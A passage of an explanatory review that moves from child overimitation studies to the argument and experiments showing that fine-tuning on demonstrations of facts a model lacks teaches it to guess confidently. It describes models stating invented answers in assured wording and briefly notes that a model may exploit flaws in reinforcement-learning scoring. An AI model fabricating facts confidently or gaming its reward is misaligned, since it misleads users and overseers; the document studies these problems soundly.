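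Not every cue to convention has this effect. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, expected children to see an inefficient routine as more normative if two people coordinated to perform it. But the 101 children they tested, aged 3 to 6, copied at similar rates after joint and individual demonstrations. The box in the study was opaque, which makes the copying harder to interpret.

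### Eye contact and instruction

Adults often signal that they are teaching by making eye contact with the child or speaking to them. Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy holds that children take such signals to mean that what follows is general knowledge worth having. This would help children learn, because much of what adults do has no obvious purpose, and a look or a word can show which parts matter. In one study, 14-month-olds were more likely to switch on a lamp with their head when the adult had addressed them than when they had only seen her do it, although she was also closer to the infants she addressed.

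Teaching signals do not seem essential to overimitation. Hoehl, Zettersten and colleagues (2014) compared a friendly adult who spoke to 5-year-olds and looked at them with a stranger who did neither. The children copied the useless actions about equally often with both, even though they were alone with the box when their turn came. The visitors who copied a stranger at Edinburgh Zoo had no instruction either.

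Marsh and colleagues varied only eye contact. In some trials, the demonstrator looked at the child for about a second just before the useless action. This made no overall difference, but it reduced copying among the older children. The researchers suggest that the look may have drawn attention to how pointless the action was, or encouraged the children to focus on learning about the object, but they proposed both explanations after seeing the result.

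Children may be more likely to copy unnecessary actions when they know the demonstrator has been taught. *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping 'over-imitation'* reports an experiment with children aged 4 to 7. In one condition, children saw a person who had been taught about a box use an inefficient method on it, and an untaught person use a more efficient one. In the other condition, both people were untaught. Knowing about the teaching increased copying only among 6- and 7-year-olds. Evidence of teaching can therefore strengthen overimitation, but children also overimitate without it.

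### Copying as Bayesian inference

Some of this selectivity follows from ordinary reasoning under uncertainty. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, treat copying as Bayesian inference, in which the learner considers how likely the demonstration would be under each possible explanation. They report that children's imitation depends, roughly, on how reliably the actions lead to the effect (statistical evidence) and whether the demonstrator is teaching (pedagogical evidence).

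A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a child thinks there is a 10% chance that tapping is needed to open a box, which gives odds of 1 to 9. A knowledgeable adult would always tap if it were needed, and would tap needlessly only one time in 20. When the adult taps, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{1}{0.05}=\frac{20}{9}$$

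The probability that tapping is needed rises to 20/29, or about 69%. If losing the reward would be five times as bad as the effort of tapping, the child should tap whenever this probability is above 20%. Other demonstrations lead to different results:

| What the child sees | Odds that tapping is needed | Probability | Worth tapping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knowledgeable adult taps on purpose | 20 to 9 | 69% | yes |
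| A novice taps at random while experimenting | 1 to 9 | 10% | no |
| The adult taps, then someone else opens the box without tapping | 2 to 9 | 18% | no |
| The adult taps a clear box | 20 to 99 | 17% | no |

Neither the novice's tap nor an accidental one changes the child's belief about whether tapping is needed, because each is equally likely whether or not it is. The third row assumes that, if tapping were needed, the box would still open without it one time in ten. For the clear box, the child starts out thinking there is only a 1% chance that tapping matters.

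Children do copy with clear boxes, and in this example they would if they trusted adults more. A child who thinks that adults act needlessly only one time in 100 would put the probability that the tap is necessary at about 50%, and should tap. Causal encoding is roughly the extreme case, in which the child assumes that adults never act needlessly and so takes every deliberate step as necessary, whatever the box looks like.

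Bayesian inference can also support the normative explanation. A child who is certain that the tap has no physical effect can still wonder whether it is part of the activity, and a deliberate tap by someone who knows the activity is good evidence that it is. Bayesian inference is therefore compatible with the other explanations, because it describes how children could draw a conclusion from a demonstration but does not specify which question they are trying to answer.

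One result does not fit the example well. Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2012) showed 5-year-olds videos of an adult or a child who said they did or did not know how a box worked. The 5-year-olds copied more useless actions from the adult than from the child, but what the person said about their knowledge made no significant difference. The 5-year-olds may have treated age as a better guide to knowledge than the person's own claim.

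### A useful default

Whiten and colleagues suggest that children copy everything at first and drop the unnecessary parts later, which *Social Learning in the Real-World* calls "copy-all, refine later". This strategy is useful because children grow up among tools and customs that they cannot work out for themselves. Copying a useless step usually does little harm, but leaving out an essential one can ruin the whole task. The explanation does not require the child to believe anything definite about the tap. Causal encoding should produce very faithful copying with little flexibility, while a child who copies everything by default can revise that approach with experience.

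There is some evidence of such revision. Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2013) let some 5-year-olds explore a box and showed others a solution. Both groups later saw alternative solutions with useless actions added, and the children who had explored were less likely to copy these actions. But exploring first does not always reduce copying, and it did not for the Bushman children. The default could also explain why adults copy at high rates, if they fall back on it whenever an object is new to them.

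Legare and Nielsen (2015), in *Imitation and Innovation*, describe how researchers have linked faithful imitation to cumulative culture, in which skills and customs build up over generations. Suppose a recipe includes a long soak that removes a poison nobody can taste. A cook who drops every step without an obvious purpose will eventually drop the soak. A community of faithful copiers will keep it, even if nobody remembers what it is for, and later cooks can improve the rest of the recipe. The community will also keep some useless steps.

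This account explains what overimitation is good for, so it is compatible with any of the other motives. A child who taps because it is "the right way" preserves the routine as well as one who thinks the tap opens the box. But the evidence for the account is indirect. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* argues that selective copying supports a cultural function, because children tend to copy the people most likely to have useful knowledge. For example, they prefer to copy an adult on a new task and a peer on a familiar one. Heyes has objected that general processes such as attention might produce the same pattern, in which case the pattern would not show that imitation evolved to transmit culture.

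Marin and colleagues note that almost all overimitation tasks, if not all, have a visible product or reward, whereas many rituals have neither. Experiments with the usual puzzle box may therefore be better evidence of how children learn practical skills than of how they learn a prayer.

### What makes children copy less

Nielsen and Blank found that the demonstrator's absence can strongly affect overimitation. In a conformity experiment that Over and Carpenter describe, four-year-olds went along with a majority's obviously wrong judgment on about 40% of trials when they answered in public, but almost never in private. Privacy has a less clear effect on overimitation, and many children still copy when they are alone. They may have already absorbed the norm, or they may not be thinking about the audience at all.

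Seeing an efficient alternative can also reduce overimitation, depending on who demonstrates it. In the experiment by Hoehl, Zettersten and colleagues, a second adult later opened the box without the useless actions. Children switched to the efficient method if this adult addressed them, but if she ignored them, those who had learned the longer routine from a friendly adult mostly kept to it. These children had just seen that the extra steps were unnecessary, so causal encoding could explain their behavior only if they still believed the steps were needed. Hu and Li (2025), cited by Marin and colleagues, found that an efficient demonstration by a robot did not reduce overimitation in 5- and 6-year-olds.

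Children also copy less when the experimenter presents the task as a way to get a result rather than as a convention, but the size of this effect varies by place. Clegg and Legare found that children in the United States and Vanuatu both copied at high rates when the experimenter presented the task as a convention. When she presented it as practical, children in Vanuatu copied more than American children. Parents in Vanuatu were also more likely than American parents to see conformity as a sign of intelligence and good behavior, which may partly explain the difference.

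The evidence on ineffective or unreliable demonstrators is less direct, because much of it concerns imitation in general rather than the copying of unnecessary actions. Children tend not to copy mistakes and failed attempts, and they are more willing to copy people who have proved competent and reliable. They also copy more exactly after struggling with a similar task themselves, presumably because they are less confident in their own judgment. However, an adult who performs a pointless action and then smoothly opens the box has not obviously shown incompetence.

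The disadvantages of copying unnecessary actions deter children less than one might expect. In a race that Lyons and colleagues set up in 2011, children repeatedly lost to an orangutan puppet because they kept performing the useless steps. A child who thought the steps were necessary would behave this way, but so would one who thought they were part of the rules and did not want to cheat. The race therefore does little to distinguish between causal encoding and norms as explanations.

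### Motives that shift with the situation

No single motive explains all these results. Children who stop copying when the parts of an object no longer touch are evidently paying attention to causes. Children who tap a lid and then call the tap silly are not simply confused about causes, and those who correct a puppet want more than the demonstrator's approval. The main motive seems to depend on the child's age and the situation.

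Hoehl and colleagues try to say when each motive should dominate. They assume that children usually have some wish to go along with the demonstrator, and they combine the strength of this motive with how far the situation makes the child focus on learning an efficient method:

| Motivation to go along | Focus on learning an efficient method | Little focus on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, for instance because the action harms someone | little copying | little copying |
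| Ordinary, with no outside pressure | little copying, especially of actions that could not affect the reward | fairly frequent copying |
| Strong, because of social pressure | frequent copying, even of actions that never touch the box | frequent copying, even of actions that never touch the box |

This account explains most of the published findings, but Hoehl and colleagues developed it already knowing those findings, so new predictions test it better. They predicted, for example, that children would rarely overimitate someone they disliked, whatever the situation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) suggests that this is only partly true. Children copied antisocial and prosocial demonstrators equally at first, and favored the prosocial ones only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. Their feelings about the demonstrator may therefore have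 little influence until they realize they have a choice.

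## The argument that imitating a better-informed demonstrator teaches guessing

Psychologists must infer from behavior why a child copies a useless step. In SFT, developers specify the loss that drives the copying, so researchers can reason from the loss to the behavior. Some have argued on this basis that a model trained to imitate someone better informed will learn to make things up.

The AI researcher Leo Gao made the argument in December 2021, as a point about behavior cloning in general. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made it in a talk in April 2023, and Goldberg expanded on Schulman's version in an essay the same month. The three versions differ in emphasis, but they share these steps:

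1. The demonstrator knows things that the model does not.
2. The loss rewards the model for matching the demonstrator's text, and for nothing else.
3. The model sees the prompt and the answer, but not the knowledge that the answer rested on.
4. The closest imitation available to the model is therefore to guess whatever is missing and write as an informed person would.

Schulman illustrated this with two questions about films, according to the news site The Decoder. He described a language model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning as learning a function that looks up answers in it. One demonstration asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "Sci-Fi". The graph already contains that fact, so the model learns only the behavior of giving the correct answer. Another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han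 Solo and answers "Solo". If the graph lacks that title, the model learns to answer even when the graph doesn't contain the answer, although this demonstration has the same form as the first, a question followed by a short correct reply.

Goldberg limits the argument to requests for a true answer that has to come from the model's own knowledge. It does not apply to requests for a summary, because everything the model needs is in the prompt, or to requests for a story, because invention is welcome there.

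### Drawing the missing fact from the prior

Gao condensed the reasoning into one formula:

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here *x* is what the demonstrator writes, and *h* is information the demonstrator had and the model lacks. *P(h)* is the model's prior, the probability of each value of *h* given everything the model does have. *P(x|h)* is the probability that the demonstrator writes *x* when *h* is true. The loss, averaged over many demonstrations, is lowest when the model gives each text the probability *P(x)*. Sampling from *P(x)* is equivalent to drawing a value of *h* from the prior and then writing as if one had observed it. The formula describes the output of an ideal imitator, which need not carry out these two steps internally.

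Suppose the demonstrators write short biographies and look up every birthplace. For some group of little-known people, the model's prior puts 0.10 on one city and 0.05 on each of 18 others, which adds up to 1. The demonstrators always write "She was born in" followed by the right city, so each version of the sentence gets exactly the prior probability of its city. If the prior is well calibrated, the chance that a sampled answer is right is

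$$0.10^2+18\times 0.05^2=0.055$$

Out of 1,000 such answers, about 55 would be right, and all would have the same confident wording. A model that always chose the most likely city would do better, but would still be wrong 90% of the time.

Saying "I don't know" would be more honest, but the loss penalizes it. If the model matches the prior, the city adds an average of 2.93 to the loss. If the model put 90% of its probability on an admission of ignorance, each city would keep only a tenth of its probability, and the average would rise to 5.23. No demonstration contains the admission, so giving it any probability cannot lower the loss.

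Adding some admissions of ignorance to the data does not solve the problem. If the demonstrators fail to find the birthplace 4% of the time and say so, the ideal imitator will also say so 4% of the time, even though it lacks the answer far more often. Gao made the same point about clarifying questions. Someone with good common sense rarely needs to ask them, and a model with less common sense that copies this person will ask just as rarely and fill the gaps with guesses. According to The Decoder, Schulman thought demonstrations could teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when.

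Gao called this miscalibration, although the model's probabilities for the 19 cities may be calibrated and only its wording overconfident. He was especially worried that if developers forget to supply a piece of information, the model will fill it in and nothing in the output will alert them.

All three saw reinforcement learning as a possible solution, because it scores answers that the model itself has produced. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0. Naming the most likely city earns an average of −0.8, so abstaining is better. Goldberg suggested a similar scale, with very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors, but said it is hard to get right. Gao warned that a model may also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's method at the time had a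 further problem, because its scores were learned from human rankings of answers. Rankings show which of two answers is better but not by how much, so they give little guidance on when a guess is worth the risk.

### When the model knows more than the demonstrator

The formula also covers the reverse case, in which a model that knows more than its demonstrator learns to behave as if it knew less. It may ask for information it doesn't need, because the demonstrator needed it, and then ignore what it knows so that its decision matches the demonstrator's. Gao considered this less dangerous than guessing, but wasteful and likely to make people underestimate the model. Both problems can occur in the same model if the demonstrator knows more than the model in one field and less in another.

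The model and the demonstrator can also differ in skill while having the same information. Gao imagined a task in which using a calculator slightly reduces the reward. A model that copies someone better than it at mental arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely, and one that copies someone worse will use it too often. In the second case, the model performs a step it doesn't need because the demonstrator performed it, which looks more like overimitation than the invented birthplace does.

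The demonstrator can also be another model, and when Schulman and Goldberg made their argument, developers had begun to fine-tune smaller public models on the answers of OpenAI's models, as in the Alpaca project. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but would also hallucinate more. Goldberg added that the student may copy the teacher's abstentions, which follow the gaps in the teacher's knowledge rather than the student's own. For any one question there are four possibilities:

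| | The student has the fact | The student lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher answers | learns to answer from knowledge | learns to guess |
| The teacher abstains | learns to withhold | learns to abstain when it should |

Imitating a careful teacher therefore does not necessarily make a student careful, because the student benefits from the teacher's caution only where neither of them knows the facts.

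### How large and how visible is the gap?

One objection to the argument is that the demonstrator need not know more than the model. Developers could put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, leaving no *h* to guess. Gao agreed that this would work in theory but thought it impractical, because people rely on so much information without noticing it. A large model may also know more facts than the person writing its demonstrations, but a specialist writing about their own field or a crowd worker with a search engine can still supply facts the model lacks. Becker and colleagues found many such gaps in the small model they tested.

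Gao expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models, because behavior cloning gives no incentive for calibration at any level of ability. Gao may be right about the incentive, but the damage should still depend on what share of the demonstrated facts the model lacks. If it already has nearly all of them, few demonstrations will reward guessing.

A different objection is that the model may be able to detect when it lacks a fact, even though it has no access to what the demonstrator knew. Schulman thought that language models could do this, at least for simple questions. A model with an internal signal of its own confidence could in principle learn to answer when the signal is strong and abstain when it is weak. But the demonstrations have to follow that rule, and they don't if the demonstrator answers every question.

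They might reward it partially if the demonstrator and the model tend to lack the same facts. A worker without reference books will be unsure about obscure people, and so will the model, so copying the worker's abstentions could teach a roughly sensible policy. Goldberg considers a cruder version, in which developers train the model to refuse all questions of some type, such as those about people, and calls it a very weak proxy for abstaining when the answer is unknown. A person's fame would probably be a better proxy than the question's topic, but careful demonstrators look things up, so the gaps in their knowledge mostly stop matching the model's.

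### Could the model simply learn the new fact?

A model that trains on the Han Solo question may just memorize the title and then answer correctly the next time. Goldberg concedes this and considers it harmless. But developers fine-tune a model so that it will generalize beyond the few thousand questions in the training set, and he argues that generalizing from answers the model did not know means learning to make things up.

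One commenter on his essay objected that Schulman's picture makes sense only if fine-tuning changes the last few layers of the network and leaves the stored facts alone. If training updates all the weights, the commenter argued, it also updates the knowledge graph, so fine-tuning is essentially more pretraining, and nobody says pretraining teaches a model to lie. Another commenter agreed that training on "Solo" makes "Solo" more probable the next time, as it should, and asked why the knowledge would stay untouched even if only the last layers changed.

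These objections are correct about the question in the training set, but they don't settle what happens with other questions. The model can lower its loss on the Han Solo example by storing the title or by becoming more likely to offer a plausible title whenever a question asks for one. The loss does not favor storing the title, because that helps only with this question, while guessing more also helps with other demonstrations whose answers the model lacks. Repetition probably does favor storage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), for example, reports 16 passes through about 13,000 training prompts, which give a model ample opportunity to memorize.

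Goldberg's claim that his argument "provably holds" seems too strong. The formula describes a model that imitates as well as its information allows. Only measurement can show how a real network, after limited training on a few thousand examples, divides its adjustments between new facts and new habits. In *FLAME*, Lin, Luyu Gao and colleagues observed that SFT on more factual responses does not necessarily make a model more factual, which one would not expect if memorization were the only effect.

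The formula also applies to pretraining. Whoever wrote an encyclopedia entry knew the subject's birthplace, just as a demonstrator would, and Gao regarded a base model prompted to carry out a task as another case of behavior cloning. If the argument is sound, base models should guess too, and Kalai and colleagues' proof leads to a similar conclusion for facts that follow no pattern. The argument therefore explains why SFT does not discourage guessing, but it does not by itself show that SFT makes guessing more common than it was after pretraining.

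That would require a further assumption about the data. Text from the internet includes unanswered questions, doubts and disputes, whereas demonstrations for an assistant consist mostly of direct answers. Fine-tuning on them could therefore make a model more likely to give a definite answer, even if the facts were no more obscure than before. This is plausible, but it depends on what demonstrations usually contain, which developers could change.

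### The InstructGPT objection

Another commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed to results that seem to contradict the argument. The results come from InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that Ouyang and colleagues, including Schulman, built at OpenAI. They trained GPT-3 to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on human demonstrations and then applying reinforcement learning, using scores learned from human rankings. The commenter said that the model hallucinated less after SFT than it did before SFT or after reinforcement learning, and that this made the case against SFT look "very handwavy".

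The commenter read the chart correctly. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), lists hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after SFT and 17.2% after reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT paper gives a rate of 21% for the final model, which makes SFT look even better by comparison.

However, Ouyang and colleagues counted hallucinations only on closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a passage or answering questions about it, where any detail not in the input counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The demonstrator and the model work from the same passage, so the model has no missing fact to guess. Goldberg does not apply his argument to such text-grounded requests, and he expects SFT to work well on them. The result is good evidence that SFT can teach a model to stick to a text, but we can learn little from it about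 questions that the model has to answer from memory.

It is less clear why reinforcement learning made the rate worse. One possible reason is that the people who labeled the training data put helpfulness above truthfulness, and a summary with an extra detail may look more helpful. Length may also matter, because half of the contractors' demonstrations were no longer than 18 tokens, and a model that learns to write briefly has less room for additions. Ouyang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

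The rates above combine results from models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. An appendix plots each size separately without giving the values. One commenter read the plot as showing that SFT beat the final model only at 175 billion parameters, and by a small margin. That reading is hard to reconcile with the combined gap of 9.4 percentage points. If all three sizes counted equally and SFT had no advantage at the two smaller ones, the gap at the largest would have to be at least 28 points. The sizes may not have counted equally, so the breakdown remains uncertain.

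Ouyang and colleagues also ran a test closer to the kind of question the argument concerns. TruthfulQA consists of 817 short questions, many of them about popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The model gets no passage to consult. The percentages of answers that were both true and informative, with the standard question-and-answer prompt, were:

| Parameters | GPT-3 | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | InstructGPT |
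|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 26.7 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion | 18.6 | 25.3 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

InstructGPT in the last column is a variant that kept training on some pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning beat SFT at every size, as Schulman and Goldberg would expect, although the smallest InstructGPT model was barely ahead. But with this prompt, SFT did not make the models worse than GPT-3. SFT is slightly below GPT-3 in the announcement's combined scores, at 0.206 against 0.224, so the safest reading is that SFT changed little.

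The largest model's abstentions are harder to reconcile with the argument. With the same prompt, 28.4% of GPT-3's answers were true, and nearly all of these were informative. After SFT, 51.5% were true, but only about half of those were informative. The rest were true because they were noncommittal. If SFT simply taught a model to answer everything with confidence, the number of noncommittal answers should have dropped.

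This is consistent with the argument if the demonstrators were often noncommittal, since the model would then copy their caution. TruthfulQA is also a weak test of the argument, because repeating a popular myth is a different problem from lacking an obscure fact such as a birthplace, and good demonstrations may teach a model not to repeat myths in general. Most importantly, Ouyang and colleagues did not vary how many of the demonstrated facts GPT-3 had already learned, which is what should matter if Gao, Schulman and Goldberg are right.

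## Experiments on fine-tuning with facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied how many of the demonstrated facts the base model lacked. They were testing a conjecture for which they cite Gao, Schulman and Goldberg. Much of the later work builds on this experiment.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

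Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google language model, and short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Before any fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four similar questions with their answers. For every prompt they recorded the model's top answer, which it produces by always picking the most probable next token, and 16 further answers sampled from its probabilities. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

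| Category | Result before fine-tuning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | top answer right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | top answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | top answer never right, but some sampled answers are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
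| Unknown | no answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

About a third of the questions were unknown by this criterion. The label seems accurate, since models later fine-tuned on other questions correctly answered at most 3.2% of the test questions labeled unknown.

Each training set had 6,142 questions and the same mix of question types, but the share of questions whose answers the model did not know ranged from none to all. Fine-tuning ran for up to 50 passes through the data, by which point the model had memorized every training answer. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. If one fine-tuned model scores lower than another on this test, it is mostly failing on questions that PaLM 2-S could answer before fine-tuning, which is hallucination in the narrow sense. The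 score does not show whether the model has lost the fact or still has it but answers wrongly.

### Slow to learn and harmful once learned

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions typically peaked after five to ten passes through the training data. By then the model gave the training answer for most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned more of the unknown examples.

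Training sets with a larger share of unknown facts led to lower accuracy however long the training lasted. Because all the sets were the same size, more unknown facts also meant fewer known ones, and either change could have lowered accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted the unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. The deletion made almost no difference when they stopped training at peak accuracy. After all 50 passes, however, the models that had seen the unknown examples did clearly worse, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

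They summarized the pattern with a linear regression over all these training sets and all stages of training:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Accuracy is in percent, *k* is the number of known examples the model has fitted divided by the size of the whole training set, and *u* is the same for unknown examples. If the training set is half known and half unknown, and the model fits all the known examples before any unknown ones, then *k* is 0.5 and *u* is 0 at that point, and the predicted accuracy is about 40.6%. Once the model has also fitted the unknown half, the prediction falls by 4.15 points to 36.4%. Measured accuracy was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% at the end, so both predictions are more than two points too low, but the predicted drop is almost the same as the measured drop of 4.2 points.

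The regression cannot fully separate the effect of learning unknown facts from the effect of training for longer, because the two increase together. Gekhman and colleagues also trained on sets drawn from a single category, all of the same size, and these give a cleaner comparison. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Training facts | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known questions, at the peak | Highly known questions, after 50 passes |
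|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model failed on 44% of the questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt. Training for equally long on highly known facts did almost no damage. Weakly known facts did some harm, so there is no sharp line between facts that are safe to demonstrate and those that are not.

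Surprisingly, training on maybe-known facts gave better results than training on highly known facts. Most of the advantage came from test questions about maybe-known facts, where the model got 69.9% right, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. Perhaps a model that trains only on easy facts gets too little practice at retrieving facts it can recall only some of the time. Whatever the reason, a developer who kept only demonstrations of highly known facts would lose some accuracy.

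Early stopping and filtering both limited the harm in this experiment, but each has a drawback. Developers usually fine-tune on many tasks at once, and the best moment to stop may differ between tasks. Filtering requires testing what the model knows, which here took 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total.

### Effects on other kinds of question

Gekhman and colleagues held back seven question types from the training data and found that accuracy fell on those too. Fine-tuning on unknown answers to questions such as where a place is located also lowered accuracy on questions such as who founded a company. The effect was weaker, with a drop of at most about 6 points, compared with 14 on the question types used in training. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for, whereas Kaplan and colleagues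 attribute the harm mainly to interference between similar stored facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this spread with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. Through further pretraining, they taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the facts about 2,000 of these people. They used half of these 2,000 as the source of known facts for fine-tuning and the other half for test questions. The model did not see the remaining 1,000 people until fine-tuning.

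Gekhman and colleagues had decided against using invented facts. A false birthplace for Barack Obama contradicts something the model has learned instead of adding a fact it lacks, and invented people are unlike most real cases, in which the model has at least encountered the person in training. However, using invented people removes the need to estimate what the model already knows about them. Dang and colleagues repeated their main question-answering tests with real Wikidata facts and got very similar results.

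In one experiment, the fine-tuning data contained unknown facts for one attribute, such as university, and known facts for the other three. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even though the test covered only people the model had learned about in pretraining. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes, and somewhat more on real Wikidata questions. These drops occurred after only three passes through the data, so keeping training short does not reliably prevent them.

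The distribution of the unknown facts also mattered. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts for one attribute with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known facts for that attribute, accuracy declined gradually at first and steeply only when unknown facts dominated. When they removed the known facts, accuracy dropped sharply even with few unknown ones. A developer who checked only the overall share of unknown facts could therefore miss a problem. For instance, a mostly familiar dataset might contain a handful of questions about drug doses, none of which the model can answer.

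### Where the wrong answers come from

To explain why a fine-tuned model gives one wrong answer rather than another, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the model answers unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that accompanied unfamiliar questions in its training data.

They call this fallback an intelligent "blind guess". During fine-tuning, the model has trouble connecting an unfamiliar question to its answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among such questions. If *U* is the set of unfamiliar training examples and *y*_i is the demonstrated answer to example *i*, the best guess that ignores the question is

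$$P_{\text{guess}}=\arg\min_{P}\Big(-\sum_{i\in U}\log P(y_i)\Big)$$

The average loss is lowest when *P* gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in *U*. Suppose the questions are multiple choice with four options, and the correct answer is B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. A model that splits its probability evenly between B and C has an average loss of 0.69 on these questions, compared with 1.39 for a model that spreads it evenly over all four letters. The lowest-loss *P* is like Gao's formula for a model that has no information about the question and takes its prior from the fine-tuning data.

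Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the language model Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In the first copy's training data, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. In the second's, they were spread evenly on familiar questions but split between B and C on unfamiliar ones. Both copies favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% B and 50% C, whichever letter was correct. Since the two copies differed only in the answers to the unfamiliar training questions, those answers must have caused the second copy's preference for B and C.

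They then fine-tuned three copies on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. They trained the first on correct answers to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and it increasingly abstained instead. The third was a control, trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned to random questions, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

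The control behaved much as Gao predicted for a model that copies someone else's admissions of ignorance. But the copy with relabeled unfamiliar questions shows that SFT can teach a model when to abstain, which Schulman had doubted, if the demonstrated abstentions match the gaps in the model's own knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabeling on their half-and-half training set. At the peak, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% without relabeling. Relabeling also kept longer training from lowering the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

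Kang and colleagues found similar behavior in another open model, Mistral 7B. Their results show that unfamiliar examples shape the wrong answers, but the experiments compared fine-tuned models with one another, so they do not measure how many wrong answers SFT adds. Kang and colleagues also note that their account explains less about questions that are only partly familiar.

### Unknown claims in long answers

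A model either knows the answer to a short question or does not, but a biography can contain dozens of claims, only some of which the model knows. Becker and colleagues therefore sorted individual claims in the Open Assistant answers by whether Qwen3-4B-Base could recall them. They created three versions of the training data, in which known claims made up 100%, 50% or 0% of the claims that depended on knowledge. Every version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

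They tested the resulting models on two benchmarks of 500 prompts each. Biography asks about people with Wikipedia pages, and WildHalu asks about a wider range of real things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. "Supported" is the percentage of claims that passed an automatic fact-check, leaving out refusals:

| Known share in training | Claims per training response | WildHalu, supported | WildHalu, refusals | Biography, supported | Biography, refusals |
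|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

The model trained only on known claims was the most accurate on both benchmarks. But the 50% version harmed accuracy as much as the 0% version, which does not fit the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found for short answers. One possible reason is that a typical answer in the 50% version still contained several claims the model could not support, so training on most answers still rewarded guessing.

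The three models differed even more in their refusals than in their accuracy, although all three had trained on the same number of refusals. As in the random-label control on TriviaQA, a model probably learns little from refusals about when to refuse if other demonstrations confidently state facts it also doesn't know. Becker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The refusals also complicate the comparison of accuracy, because a model that refuses to write about obscure people is left with easier ones. On Biography, the model trained only on known claims made 2,679 supported claims, while the 50% model made 4,268. Combined with the percentages, these counts imply about 2,500 unsupported claims for the first model and about 6,500 for the 50% model. Training only on known claims therefore removed roughly 1,600 supported claims along with roughly 4,000 unsupported ones.

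Becker and colleagues could not keep the number of claims per training response constant, because unknown claims were rarer than known ones. This difference in length probably does not explain the result. Longer answers tend to contain a larger share of errors, so the model trained only on known claims, which had the longer training responses, should if anything have been at a disadvantage.

### Better-informed demonstrators

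Lin and colleagues compared two sets of demonstrations for the same task. They had Llama 2 7B write training biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with the help of retrieved documents. With documents, 55.4% of the facts in its biographies were correct, compared with 39.1% without them. But the model fine-tuned on the more accurate biographies was itself less accurate, with 35.7% of its facts correct, compared with 37.9% for the model fine-tuned on biographies written from memory. The gap is small and the test covered only 183 people, but more accurate demonstrations did not improve accuracy in this test. Both models stated about 13 correct facts per biography, and the one trained on the more accurate biographies stated about two more false facts than the other.

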